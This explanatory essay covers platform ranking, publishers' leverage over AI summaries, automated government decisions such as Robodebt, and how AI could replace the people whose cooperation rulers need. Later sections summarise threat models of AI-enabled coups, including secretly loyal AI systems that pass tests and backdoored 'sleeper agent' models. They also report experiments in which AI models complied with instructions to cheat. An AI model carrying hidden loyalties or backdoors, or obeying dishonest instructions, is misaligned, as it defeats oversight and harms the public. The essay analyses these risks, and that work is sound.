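Letting users choose their feeds also has drawbacks. Feed providers learn something about what their users read and need money to run their servers, so they may end up selling advertisements themselves. People might choose feeds that flatter their own side. If nearly everyone keeps the default feed, the platform loses little of its power. Some people do use specialised feeds such as Skygest, but they are probably much keener on choosing their sources than the average user.

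### Ranking by agreement across divides

"Bridging" changes what the ranking rewards. A bridging algorithm promotes content that has support from people who usually disagree, whereas an engagement ranking can reward a post that one side loves and the other attacks. X uses the method for Community Notes, the corrections that users write and attach to other people's posts. Its software models each rating of a note like this:

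predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates raters' viewpoints from patterns in their ratings, without asking anyone about their party. When only one side likes a note, viewpoint explains much of the approval. The note's score reflects the approval that viewpoint can't explain, and X displays notes that score above a threshold, which its published rules have set at about 0.4.

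Suppose raters on one side have a viewpoint of +1 and those on the other −1, all are equally generous (0), and the baseline is 0.2. Ninety people from the first side rate note A helpful (1), and ten from the second side rate it unhelpful (0). Its average rating is 0.9. To fit both groups, the score plus the note's viewpoint must equal 0.8, and the score minus the viewpoint must equal −0.2, so the score is 0.3 and the viewpoint 0.5. Note B gets an average of 0.8 from each side, which gives it a viewpoint of 0 and a score of 0.6. X would display B and not A, although A has the higher average rating. (The real software also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings.)

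*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested related ideas on whole feeds and at a much larger scale, in a field experiment with 9,386 adult social media users recruited between July and October 2024. A control group kept the platforms' normal ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives. Some of these used software that scores the text of a post for "bridging" qualities, which avoids waiting for ratings. One, called Diverse Approval, replaced posts about political or social issues with bridging posts on such issues, and another added news.

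The alternative rankings reduced polarisation without sacrificing engagement. This is encouraging because platforms have less reason to refuse a change that doesn't lose them business. But a sample this large can detect very small effects, so a statistically significant change may not be important. The experiment also tested several designs, including the one that added news, so the result doesn't show that bridging alone reduces polarisation.

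Bridging is also limited in a more basic way as a check on power, because the owner still runs the software and decides when to use it. Bridging makes it harder for one faction to push its posts to the top, but it can also bury a true claim that one side refuses to accept, and it doesn't protect against a falsehood that both sides believe.

### Can publishers bargain with Google?

AI summaries depend on the websites they summarise, which gives publishers some possible leverage, but so far publishers have had trouble using it. A publisher can tell Google not to train Gemini models on its pages, but that setting doesn't keep the pages out of AI Overviews. A stricter setting keeps them out, but it also removes the short preview under the publisher's ordinary search result, which probably reduces clicks.

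In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gained the power to set conduct rules for Google search. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews while staying in ordinary search. The European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025. In July 2026 it also ordered Google to share search data with rivals, which can include chatbots with search functions, according to Search Engine Journal. The order may help Google's competitors, but it gives publishers no say over how those competitors use their work.

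Opting out alone would also do little for a publisher. If ten newspapers cover a story and one opts out, Google can still write the summary from the other nine. The one that opted out would lose its mention in the summary and probably get few of its clicks back, because the summary would still be at the top of the page. If all ten opted out, Google might have no summary to show.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) makes the case for producers of information to bargain as a group. It starts from an old problem in economics. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and producers struggle to recover their costs. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting insights from large amounts of text used to give producers some protection. AI makes those insights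 easier to extract, so more of the value goes to companies that can collect and process information.

One paper proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users authorise trusted organisations to negotiate with AI companies over payment, reporting and permitted uses. Competitors who agree on terms together may break competition law, so governments would have to create exemptions. The paper argues that regulation alone would probably not be enough, because AI companies have political influence and countries find it hard to coordinate. It argues that open models probably would not solve the problem either, because profiting from them still takes capital.

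This argument identifies the right weakness, but the group would need to control something that AI companies can't easily replace. Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. An assistant that answers questions about current events needs fresh reporting more than Facebook does, so publishers may have more bargaining power with AI companies than they had with Meta. Writers of general reference material may have less, because models have already learned from their work. A successful bargaining body would also gain power over which publishers get paid.

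### The same lever in a government's hands

Rules meant to limit control over attention can give that control to governments. A regulator that may order a platform to change its ranking weights can affect what millions of people read, and the phrase "risks to civic discourse" is vague enough to cover speech that the government dislikes. China's chatbot rules already use safety tests to enforce political limits. An elected government could do something similar less openly, and unlike a platform's owner, it has police and courts.

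American politicians and Musk called the X fine censorship, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under The DSA*. The Commission replied that the case concerned transparency and consumer protection. The Commission has the better argument in this case, because checkmarks, advertising archives and data access don't favour any viewpoint. But it didn't publish the decision, and Fabbri could analyse it only because the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee released it. The Commission also generally keeps the evidence in such cases confidential. Since it demands openness from platforms, its own work should be easier to check.

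Lawmakers can confine the rules to matters that don't require judging opinions, such as giving users a choice of feed, opening data to researchers or testing whether a button works. A ban on using viewing time as a ranking signal also applies to every video regardless of its message. Such rules can still have political effects, because any change in ranking helps some accounts and hurts others. But they are much harder for an official to use against a particular critic than a general duty to protect civic discourse is.

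Who can enforce the rules also matters. In the Dutch case, a private group sued and independent judges decided, so the government had no control over the outcome. Middleware limits control further, because neither a platform owner nor a minister could change everyone's feed with one order. Leaving platforms unregulated gives only limited protection from government influence, since a government can still privately pressure an owner who wants contracts or favourable treatment.

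*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes taking some of these decisions away from officials. Assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minority communities, would have binding authority over AI systems that shape culture. Courts could review their decisions for compliance with fundamental rights. Random selection would make the assemblies harder for a party or company to capture. But nobody has tried the scheme, and it would require new kinds of cultural AI to get permission before release. That would be a stronger power over speech than anything in the DSA, and a government that controlled the assemblies' agenda or expert advisers could still abuse that power.

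## Automated decisions in public administration

Governments also exercise power over people through everyday decisions about who gets a benefit, a permit or a fine. Software now makes many of these decisions. Officials have traditionally had some discretion to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. When software takes over, much of that discretion moves to its designers, who rarely meet the citizens concerned and can affect all of them at once.

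### From the counter to the code

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the shift to automated decisions, using Dutch student grants as an example. "Street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, originally awarded the grants. They knew most of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. But their decisions could be arbitrary. They once gave a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for university.

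Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the decisions the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person looked at an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that followed, students entered their own data, the computers fetched further details from other agencies, and most of the staff maintained the systems.

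Officials in the Netherlands also lost discretion over speeding fines. A police officer used to be able to let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Citizens gain something from automation, because software doesn't base decisions on what an official happens to notice, such as who came by car. But someone still has to turn the law into code and decide what its vague terms mean. An administrative court later rejected the way the designers of the student grant system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses. Their interpretation applied to all students, whereas an official who misread the rule would have affected only the students he or she dealt with.

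According to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions by 2014. They also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Data analysts now hold discretion alongside programmers, since they help define which cases count as risky. Agencies also reuse one another's results. The tax office's figure for someone's income goes into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested benefits, so one wrong figure can lead to several wrong decisions.

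*Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* argues that an algorithm has no discretion, but can restrict the discretion that legislators expected people to exercise. This view seems right for systems that apply fixed rules, and it keeps responsibility with the people who chose those rules. The shift is incomplete because some officials keep a little discretion by choosing how to enter a case into the system. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and were unsure whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

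### One mistake, many cases

Suppose an agency's software processes 100,000 benefit cases and wrongly flags 2% of them as overpaid. If 5% of those 2,000 people appeal and win, the agency corrects 100 errors and leaves 1,900 in place. A manager who sees only 100 successful appeals in 100,000 cases might well conclude that the system works.

A hundred officials deciding cases by hand could make as many mistakes as a program, but only with the program could one person double that number in an afternoon. Suppose the program checks 100,000 people, flags every case with a risk score above 80, and wrongly flags 2% of them, or 2,000 people. If someone lowers the threshold to 70 and the share wrongly flagged rises to 4%, another 2,000 people get a demand for money they don't owe, even though Parliament hasn't changed the law and no official has looked at their files.

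Identical errors should be easier to correct, since one ruling against the method could clear all 2,000 cases. But the agency would have to apply the ruling to people who never appealed, which the Australian agency did not do.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare department ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments. A Royal Commission, an independent inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, reported on it in 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains what went wrong.

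The department had long compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Officials used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients were asked to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and treated the average as their income for each fortnight. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so the average could not show how much people with varying earnings were entitled to.

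Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 between July and December, or A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits until June. Averaged over the year, her income is A$500 a fortnight. If benefits start to fall once someone earns more than A$150 a fortnight (an invented figure), the software calculates that the government overpaid her in all 13 fortnights when she had no income, and she gets a bill for money she doesn't owe. This method used simple division and involved no machine learning.

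By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, the number of cases it had previously reviewed in a year. In its own trials, only about 40% of people had made contact. By the end of January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

The scheme had very little contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to force people online. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

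Bodies that should have stopped the scheme also failed to stop it. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked whether averaging was legal, but accepted the department's assurances and left the question out of his 2017 report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018, outside solicitors sent draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised.

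Two people, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General then advised the government that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on it. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. A further settlement of A$475 million, which needed court approval, would bring the total cost to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three known suicides.

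The software worked as its designers intended. In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no new legislation was necessary and didn't mention averaging. Automation applied an unlawful policy to many more cases, and officials and ministers then protected the policy.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with accusations of fraud. In October 2013, its computer system, MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases automatically. It applied programmed rules to differences between records, and could treat a claimant's failure to answer a questionnaire as fraud. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024), the state later admitted that it had imposed large fines automatically and that no human had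 checked the computer's conclusions. The agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some lost their homes. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) recounts that when claimants challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence.

The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS applies to findings that no human had reviewed (InsuranceNewsNet, *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*). The agency eventually re-examined 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people and reversed 85% of them (Michigan Building Trades, *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*, 2017). A third figure, 92%, comes from appeals and is a less reliable overall rate because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

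The state auditor found that in 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency had not properly notified people it accused of fraud, leaving many unable to appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency changed the system in 2015 after public criticism and lawsuits. A federal settlement committed it to reviewing every computer-generated case, and a judge approved a further $20 million for victims in January 2024.

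In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a machine-learning model trained on earlier cases to score applications for risk, and nationality was among the factors. Officials investigated applicants with high scores without knowing why they had scored high. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that a high score in practice created a presumption of guilt that applicants could hardly overcome.

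The model chose whom to investigate, but a much simpler rule caused most of the financial damage. The authority could demand back a whole year's benefit if parents had made even a small mistake, such as failing to prove they had paid their full share of the costs. Tens of thousands of families fell into debt. Appeals failed because the courts, including the highest administrative court, upheld this strict reading of the law until 2019. Journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the case, and in December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the result an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned the next month. Choosing families at random would have removed the bias, but the rule would still have put people into debt over small mistakes.

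### What language models add

Robodebt and MiDAS produced debts and accusations. Language models can also summarise a file, choose which documents an official reads and draft the decision. Niu thinks this could leave officials formally in charge while practical control moves to whoever runs the software.

The Chancellor Trap is named after a recurring problem in imperial China. Under the Tang dynasty, emperors who wanted faster communication let palace eunuchs carry military documents. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. A famine report that arrived after he had approved a campaign could no longer influence his decision. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all power for himself, which left the emperor with more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document, and emperors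 usually approved it.

A housing officer might have 60 files to decide in a day. For each file, an AI assistant retrieves the five documents it ranks as most relevant, summarises them and drafts a refusal. The officer can approve the draft with one click, but rejecting it means reading the whole file and writing a new letter. If a doctor's letter ranked sixth, the officer may never know it exists. Officers will also probably get more blame for a mistake if they overrode the software than if they followed it. An AI agent that can send the letter and close the file could refuse the application without the officer's approval.

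The people who choose the assistant's instructions, search settings and standard wording therefore gain some of the officer's discretion. They control the officer's view of a case much as the company behind a chatbot controls a user's view of the news. If the agency buys the assistant, an outside supplier holds part of this control.

Niu tested one implication of the theory with data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administration hides failures, countries that digitise more should have fewer publicly recorded AI incidents. Within a country, a rise of 0.1 in the UN's index of online public services (which runs from 0 to 1) was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident the following year.

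This is weak support. The estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a second method reaches significance but uses only six countries. The incident database also includes private companies' AI failures, which may have little to do with how well a government runs its websites. Niu accepts that the data can't show whether a government has fewer failures or hides them.

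Niu also presents Robodebt as an example of automation hiding harm. The Royal Commission's account only partly supports this. The debt notices made it hard for individuals to challenge their debts, but newspapers were widely reporting incorrect debts within about three months of the full launch. Ministers knew about the complaints and continued the scheme for almost three more years.

Niu's proposed remedies are useful even if the theory overstates the problem. The assistant would keep a record of the documents it retrieved but left out, so that an auditor could check whether it regularly omits medical letters, for example. Officials would have to inspect the evidence or write down a reason before approving a high-stakes draft. A separate unit could block a system's release, and each draft would come with the case against it. These measures take up some of the time that agencies buy the software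 to save, so Niu expects governments will have to require them in their purchasing rules.

### What governments use now

In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 11 agencies' official lists included 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. These counts give little idea of the effect on citizens, because a tool for summarising meetings and a tool for assessing benefit claims each count as one.

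In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut spending, used a language model to look for unnecessary contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the model processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them by June. Officials said that staff reviewed the decisions, so the errors don't show that any particular cancellation was wrong. But whoever wrote the model's instructions helped to decide which contracts those staff would examine.

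In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used it for an unpublished aviation rule. According to meeting notes, the department's top lawyer said its rules only had to be "good enough". American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and respond to public comments, so outsiders can still catch mistakes, but that may be harder if AI lets a department propose rules faster than they can review them.

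For its report *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) reviewed 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. One regulator states that it doesn't use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculates fees automatically. An inventory that counts only AI can therefore omit simple automation, and might well have omitted Robodebt.

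Since November 2025, an automated tool has also decided how much support older Australians qualify for. As iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* explains, human assessors collect the information but can't override the result, even when they can see that it's wrong. Many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened got a lower classification. By July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman was investigating. Some of the decisions may have been correct, so the number of requests isn't an error rate.

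### Do officials catch the mistakes?

Governments usually answer such worries by promising that a human will review the computer's recommendations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are often unable to do this, and that the promise makes it easier to adopt bad systems. Experimental results are more mixed.

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people to make hypothetical decisions about teachers, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whoever gave it. This is worrying because reviewers who do so let through the errors that a biased system is most likely to make. The third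 experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

Officials sometimes catch errors in automated scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff who screened calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, during a period when a technical fault was producing some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had other information about each family that they could compare with the score.

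In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge risk scores in randomly chosen bail cases. The scores did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the scores automatically would have made those decisions worse, so it was worth letting the judge depart from them.

Reviewers also have limited time and resources. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel and Das, 2026) models an official who can override recommended decisions only a limited number of times before a deadline. The best strategy is to override only when the benefit exceeds a threshold, which changes with the number of overrides and the time remaining. In data from a homelessness service, overrides were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. The data don't show why, but they suggest that someone's chance of an override may depend partly on when they ask.

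Michigan's agency reversed 85% of all its accusations, and 93% of those that no human had reviewed. Assuming that half of the accusations were unreviewed, it reversed about 77% of those that a human had reviewed. In that case, human review may have helped a little, but most of the accusations that passed it were still wrong.

Human review seems to work best when officials have their own information about the case, enough time to use it and the authority to change the result. The Allegheny staff had independent information. Australia's aged-care assessors also have it, but they cannot change the result. A housing officer who reads only the assistant's summary might have that authority but no other information to check the summary against.

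### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the best-known rule on automated decisions, generally gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A government can make exceptions by law if that law protects people's rights and interests. Other exceptions rest on a contract or on consent, and in those cases the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

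Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it once looked easy for an agency to avoid it by having an official approve every result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that officials nearly always follow. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data. A complicated formula isn't enough, and a company can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets.

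The EU's AI Act classes many government systems as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. It requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and providers must take account of people's tendency to over-rely on a system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The Act also generally excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not cover a new system like Robodebt, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

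Guidance issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 requires American federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect access to government benefits, before using it. They must also assess its effects, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers. A president can withdraw the guidance, and it doesn't give citizens a right to sue.

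Australia has been slow to regulate automated decisions, despite having plenty of reason to. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended clear routes to review, plain explanations, published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle. In September 2026 there was still no general law on automated decisions, so Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill. Her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the bill includes a right to know when a computer has made a decision and a power for humans to override it. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own framework.

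A 2026 Australian disability insurance bill would let computers make decisions that involve discretion. This may be lawful, because the bill would provide the express legal authority that Australia's legislative drafters say a system needs to make decisions under a statute (OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note*, 2026). But legal authority doesn't make the decisions accurate or easy to challenge. In the same guidance, the drafters warn of "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period".

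### Does AI destroy institutions?

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI damages institutions even when it works as intended. They call current AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and a free press, and give three reasons. People who hand their thinking to AI stop developing and passing on expertise. Quick automated answers bypass the points at which colleagues would reflect, disagree and change course. And people who deal with machines instead of one another lose the habits of cooperation that institutions depend on.

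The law professor and dean Andrew Perlman replied to Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI destroys institutions in a January 2026 paper, which he drafted with help from Claude. He argues that they compare AI with institutions as they should work, whereas many people deal with institutions that are slow, unfair or out of reach. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Perlman would judge each use of AI by weighing its benefits against its harms. The law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, thinks this reply somewhat misses the point, because institutions are valuable for more than the services they deliver. But he also suspects that AI is speeding up a decline in institutions that began long before it.

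The benefits scandals give each side some support. Robodebt removed officials who would have examined a file and phoned an employer, which meant losing many chances to notice a mistake. Hartzog and Silbey fear this kind of loss, and it would matter much more if a government wanted officials to carry out unlawful orders. But the lawyers, ministers, Ombudsman and senior civil servants who were still there also failed. In the Netherlands, judges upheld the rule that ruined families. A comparison with institutions at their best would leave out these failures.

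Some automated services have also improved. Research cited by Bovens and Zouridis found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when they were fully supported by expert systems, programs that apply coded legal rules. In ordinary cases, Dutch parents only have to check a prepared application for child benefit, and the payment changes automatically as the child gets older. *Digital discretion*, a review of research on technology and frontline officials, concludes that digital systems can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. A parent with a routine claim may lose very little when no official is involved, but someone with an unusual illness or an irregular income is more likely to need an official who can listen and make an exception.

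## Replacing the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers need

An official who can make an exception for a citizen can also refuse an order from above. Rulers have always faced this risk, because nobody can police a city, count votes or move tanks alone. If software and robots did that work and always obeyed, a ruler could do things that now require thousands of willing people. Nobody has yet seized a country this way, and the argument that someone could do so depends on AI being able to replace most soldiers and officials. Researchers can already check parts of that argument against history, experiments and military plans.

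### How many supporters a ruler needs

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, uses the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. This coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy but consist of a few hundred officers and party bosses in a military dictatorship.

The size of the coalition affects how leaders spend money. A leader with $1 billion to spend on supporters could give $1 million each to 1,000 people, but only $100 each to 10 million. With the larger group, roads and clinics that everyone shares will probably buy more loyalty than cash. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with small coalitions reward their cronies, while leaders with large ones provide more public goods.

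Even a harsh dictator's coalition includes the soldiers, police and officials who could bring him down by refusing to work. AI that replaced them would shrink the coalition, and the theory predicts that everyone outside it would be treated worse. No ruler has ever had a coalition of almost no one, so nobody can test the prediction for that case.

### From human staff to loyal machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. The argument starts from the dependence that Bueno de Mesquita describes, then turns to automation. Davidson and his co-authors assume that AI will outperform top human experts at weapons design, cyberattacks and political strategy, and that robots will be able to fully replace soldiers. They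 expect armies to adopt these systems because they might otherwise lose to rivals that have them.

A ruler has to win and keep a general's allegiance, whereas developers can train an AI system to obey a particular person. A head of state might openly demand this loyalty and have a respectable reason to, as commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army in a hurry buys robots that developers have trained to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The robots then carry out some of the head of state's illegal orders, which could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

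AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The chief executive of an AI company whose systems do most of its research could order them to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would build the one after it, and eventually the army might buy weapons that pass every test but secretly obey him. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a cruder kind of hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A secretly loyal system would have to do much more, pursuing one person's interests in situations nobody had planned for.

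Finally, a few people might keep the strongest AI systems to themselves and use them to hack the army's robots, design weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre every opponent in court and parliament. The last two would work even if the army had no autonomous weapons.

A plotter may not need the whole army. Forethought points out that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A partly automated army could therefore be enough for a coup, but some plotters have succeeded with very few helpers and no AI because other units did not intervene. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though 80,000 Hours notes that they almost never happen in mature democracies. AI would make the most difference in those democracies and after a coup, when the winner has to govern and would normally need many more people.

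### A calculation with 20 units

Suppose a president orders the army to arrest the opposition's leaders. The plan needs 20 units and fails if any of them refuses. Each unit complies with a probability of 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is

0.9 × 0.9 × … (20 times) = 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

Suppose an order succeeds only if all 20 units obey, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of obeying. The chance of success is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If machines that always obey replace 15 of the units, only five human decisions remain, and the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If even one machine that the plan needs reliably refuses, the chance is zero.

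In practice, units' decisions are correlated, because officers hear the same broadcasts, watch one another and ask whether the order looks legal and who is likely to win. Suppose the president has an even chance of making the order look legitimate, and each unit complies with probability 0.99 if he succeeds and 0.81 if he fails. The average is still 0.9, but all 20 human units comply 42% of the time. Replacing 15 of them raises this to 65%, a much smaller gain than before. Plotters know that refusals are correlated, which is why they try to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded.

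The result also depends heavily on assuming that the plan needs every unit. If any 15 of the 20 units would be enough, and each decides independently, the order succeeds about 99% of the time without any machines. A ruler would therefore gain most by replacing people who are hard to work around, such as the only unit guarding parliament or the technicians who run the army's communications.

Machines may be even more alike than people. If all 15 run the same model, they will probably all obey or all refuse. If that model refuses unlawful orders nine times out of ten, and the five human units decide independently, the chance that an unlawful order succeeds is about 6%. This is the chance that all five human units obey (0.59) multiplied by the chance that the model does (0.1), and it is half the chance with an all-human army. Automation could therefore make a coup harder, if the model's developers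 have trained it to refuse and nobody can undo that training.

### When people refused

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused, but the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. The refusals showed the public that two senior officials thought the order was wrong. After a public outcry, Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. Software that refused the order without telling anyone would not have warned the public.

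Soldiers' refusals to obey orders have had mixed results. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities court-martialled him, and other commanders sent their soldiers in.

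Rulers choose their orders with refusal in mind. A president who expects the army to refuse an order probably never gives it, so historians have no refusal to find. The record of open refusals therefore probably understates how much the need for cooperation restrains rulers, though nobody can say by how much. This weakens the reasonable objection that obedient machines would change little because armies usually obey anyway.

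### Repression with fewer people

Watching a population takes a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants, in a country of some 16 million people. Software that recognises faces or sorts messages can do part of this work without staff who might leak a file or warn a friend.

Some evidence suggests that such software helps governments prevent protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Authorities bought more of it after protests, and unrest fell after the purchases.

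*From Democracies to Autocracies* traced six systems from conception to current use: American number-plate cameras, British facial recognition vans, a Dutch system for screening welfare applicants, an Israeli system that marks people as military targets, a Chinese policing platform and Moscow's facial recognition network. Users' failure to follow the rules on human oversight was one of the features that enabled authoritarian practices. An official who approves whatever the system suggests is no more of an obstacle to a ruler than a machine would be. The paper also warns about fragmented systems, in which responsibility is spread so widely that nobody can be held to account. Because it relies on public sources about systems that are often kept secret, it can identify such features but can't measure how much repression they caused.

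### Asking people and machines to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a *Nature* paper reporting 13 experiments, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared how people and AI models respond to improper requests. In one task, a participant earned 1 cent for reporting that a die had shown a one, 2 cents for a two and so on, which made it profitable to lie. Participants wrote instructions for someone else to do the reporting, and the researchers gave them to both people and AI models. A second task involved declaring income, with a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

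When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. In the die task, a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models. Only an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the request, stopped most of their cheating.

Those four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current ones would comply. When Martorell and colleagues asked newer models for help with power grabs, the models often didn't refuse either.

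In the same experiments, about 95% of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they could instead set a machine's dial anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let them profit from a lie without asking for one. A minister could similarly tell an AI system to restore order by the weekend without mentioning the unlawful arrests that might follow.

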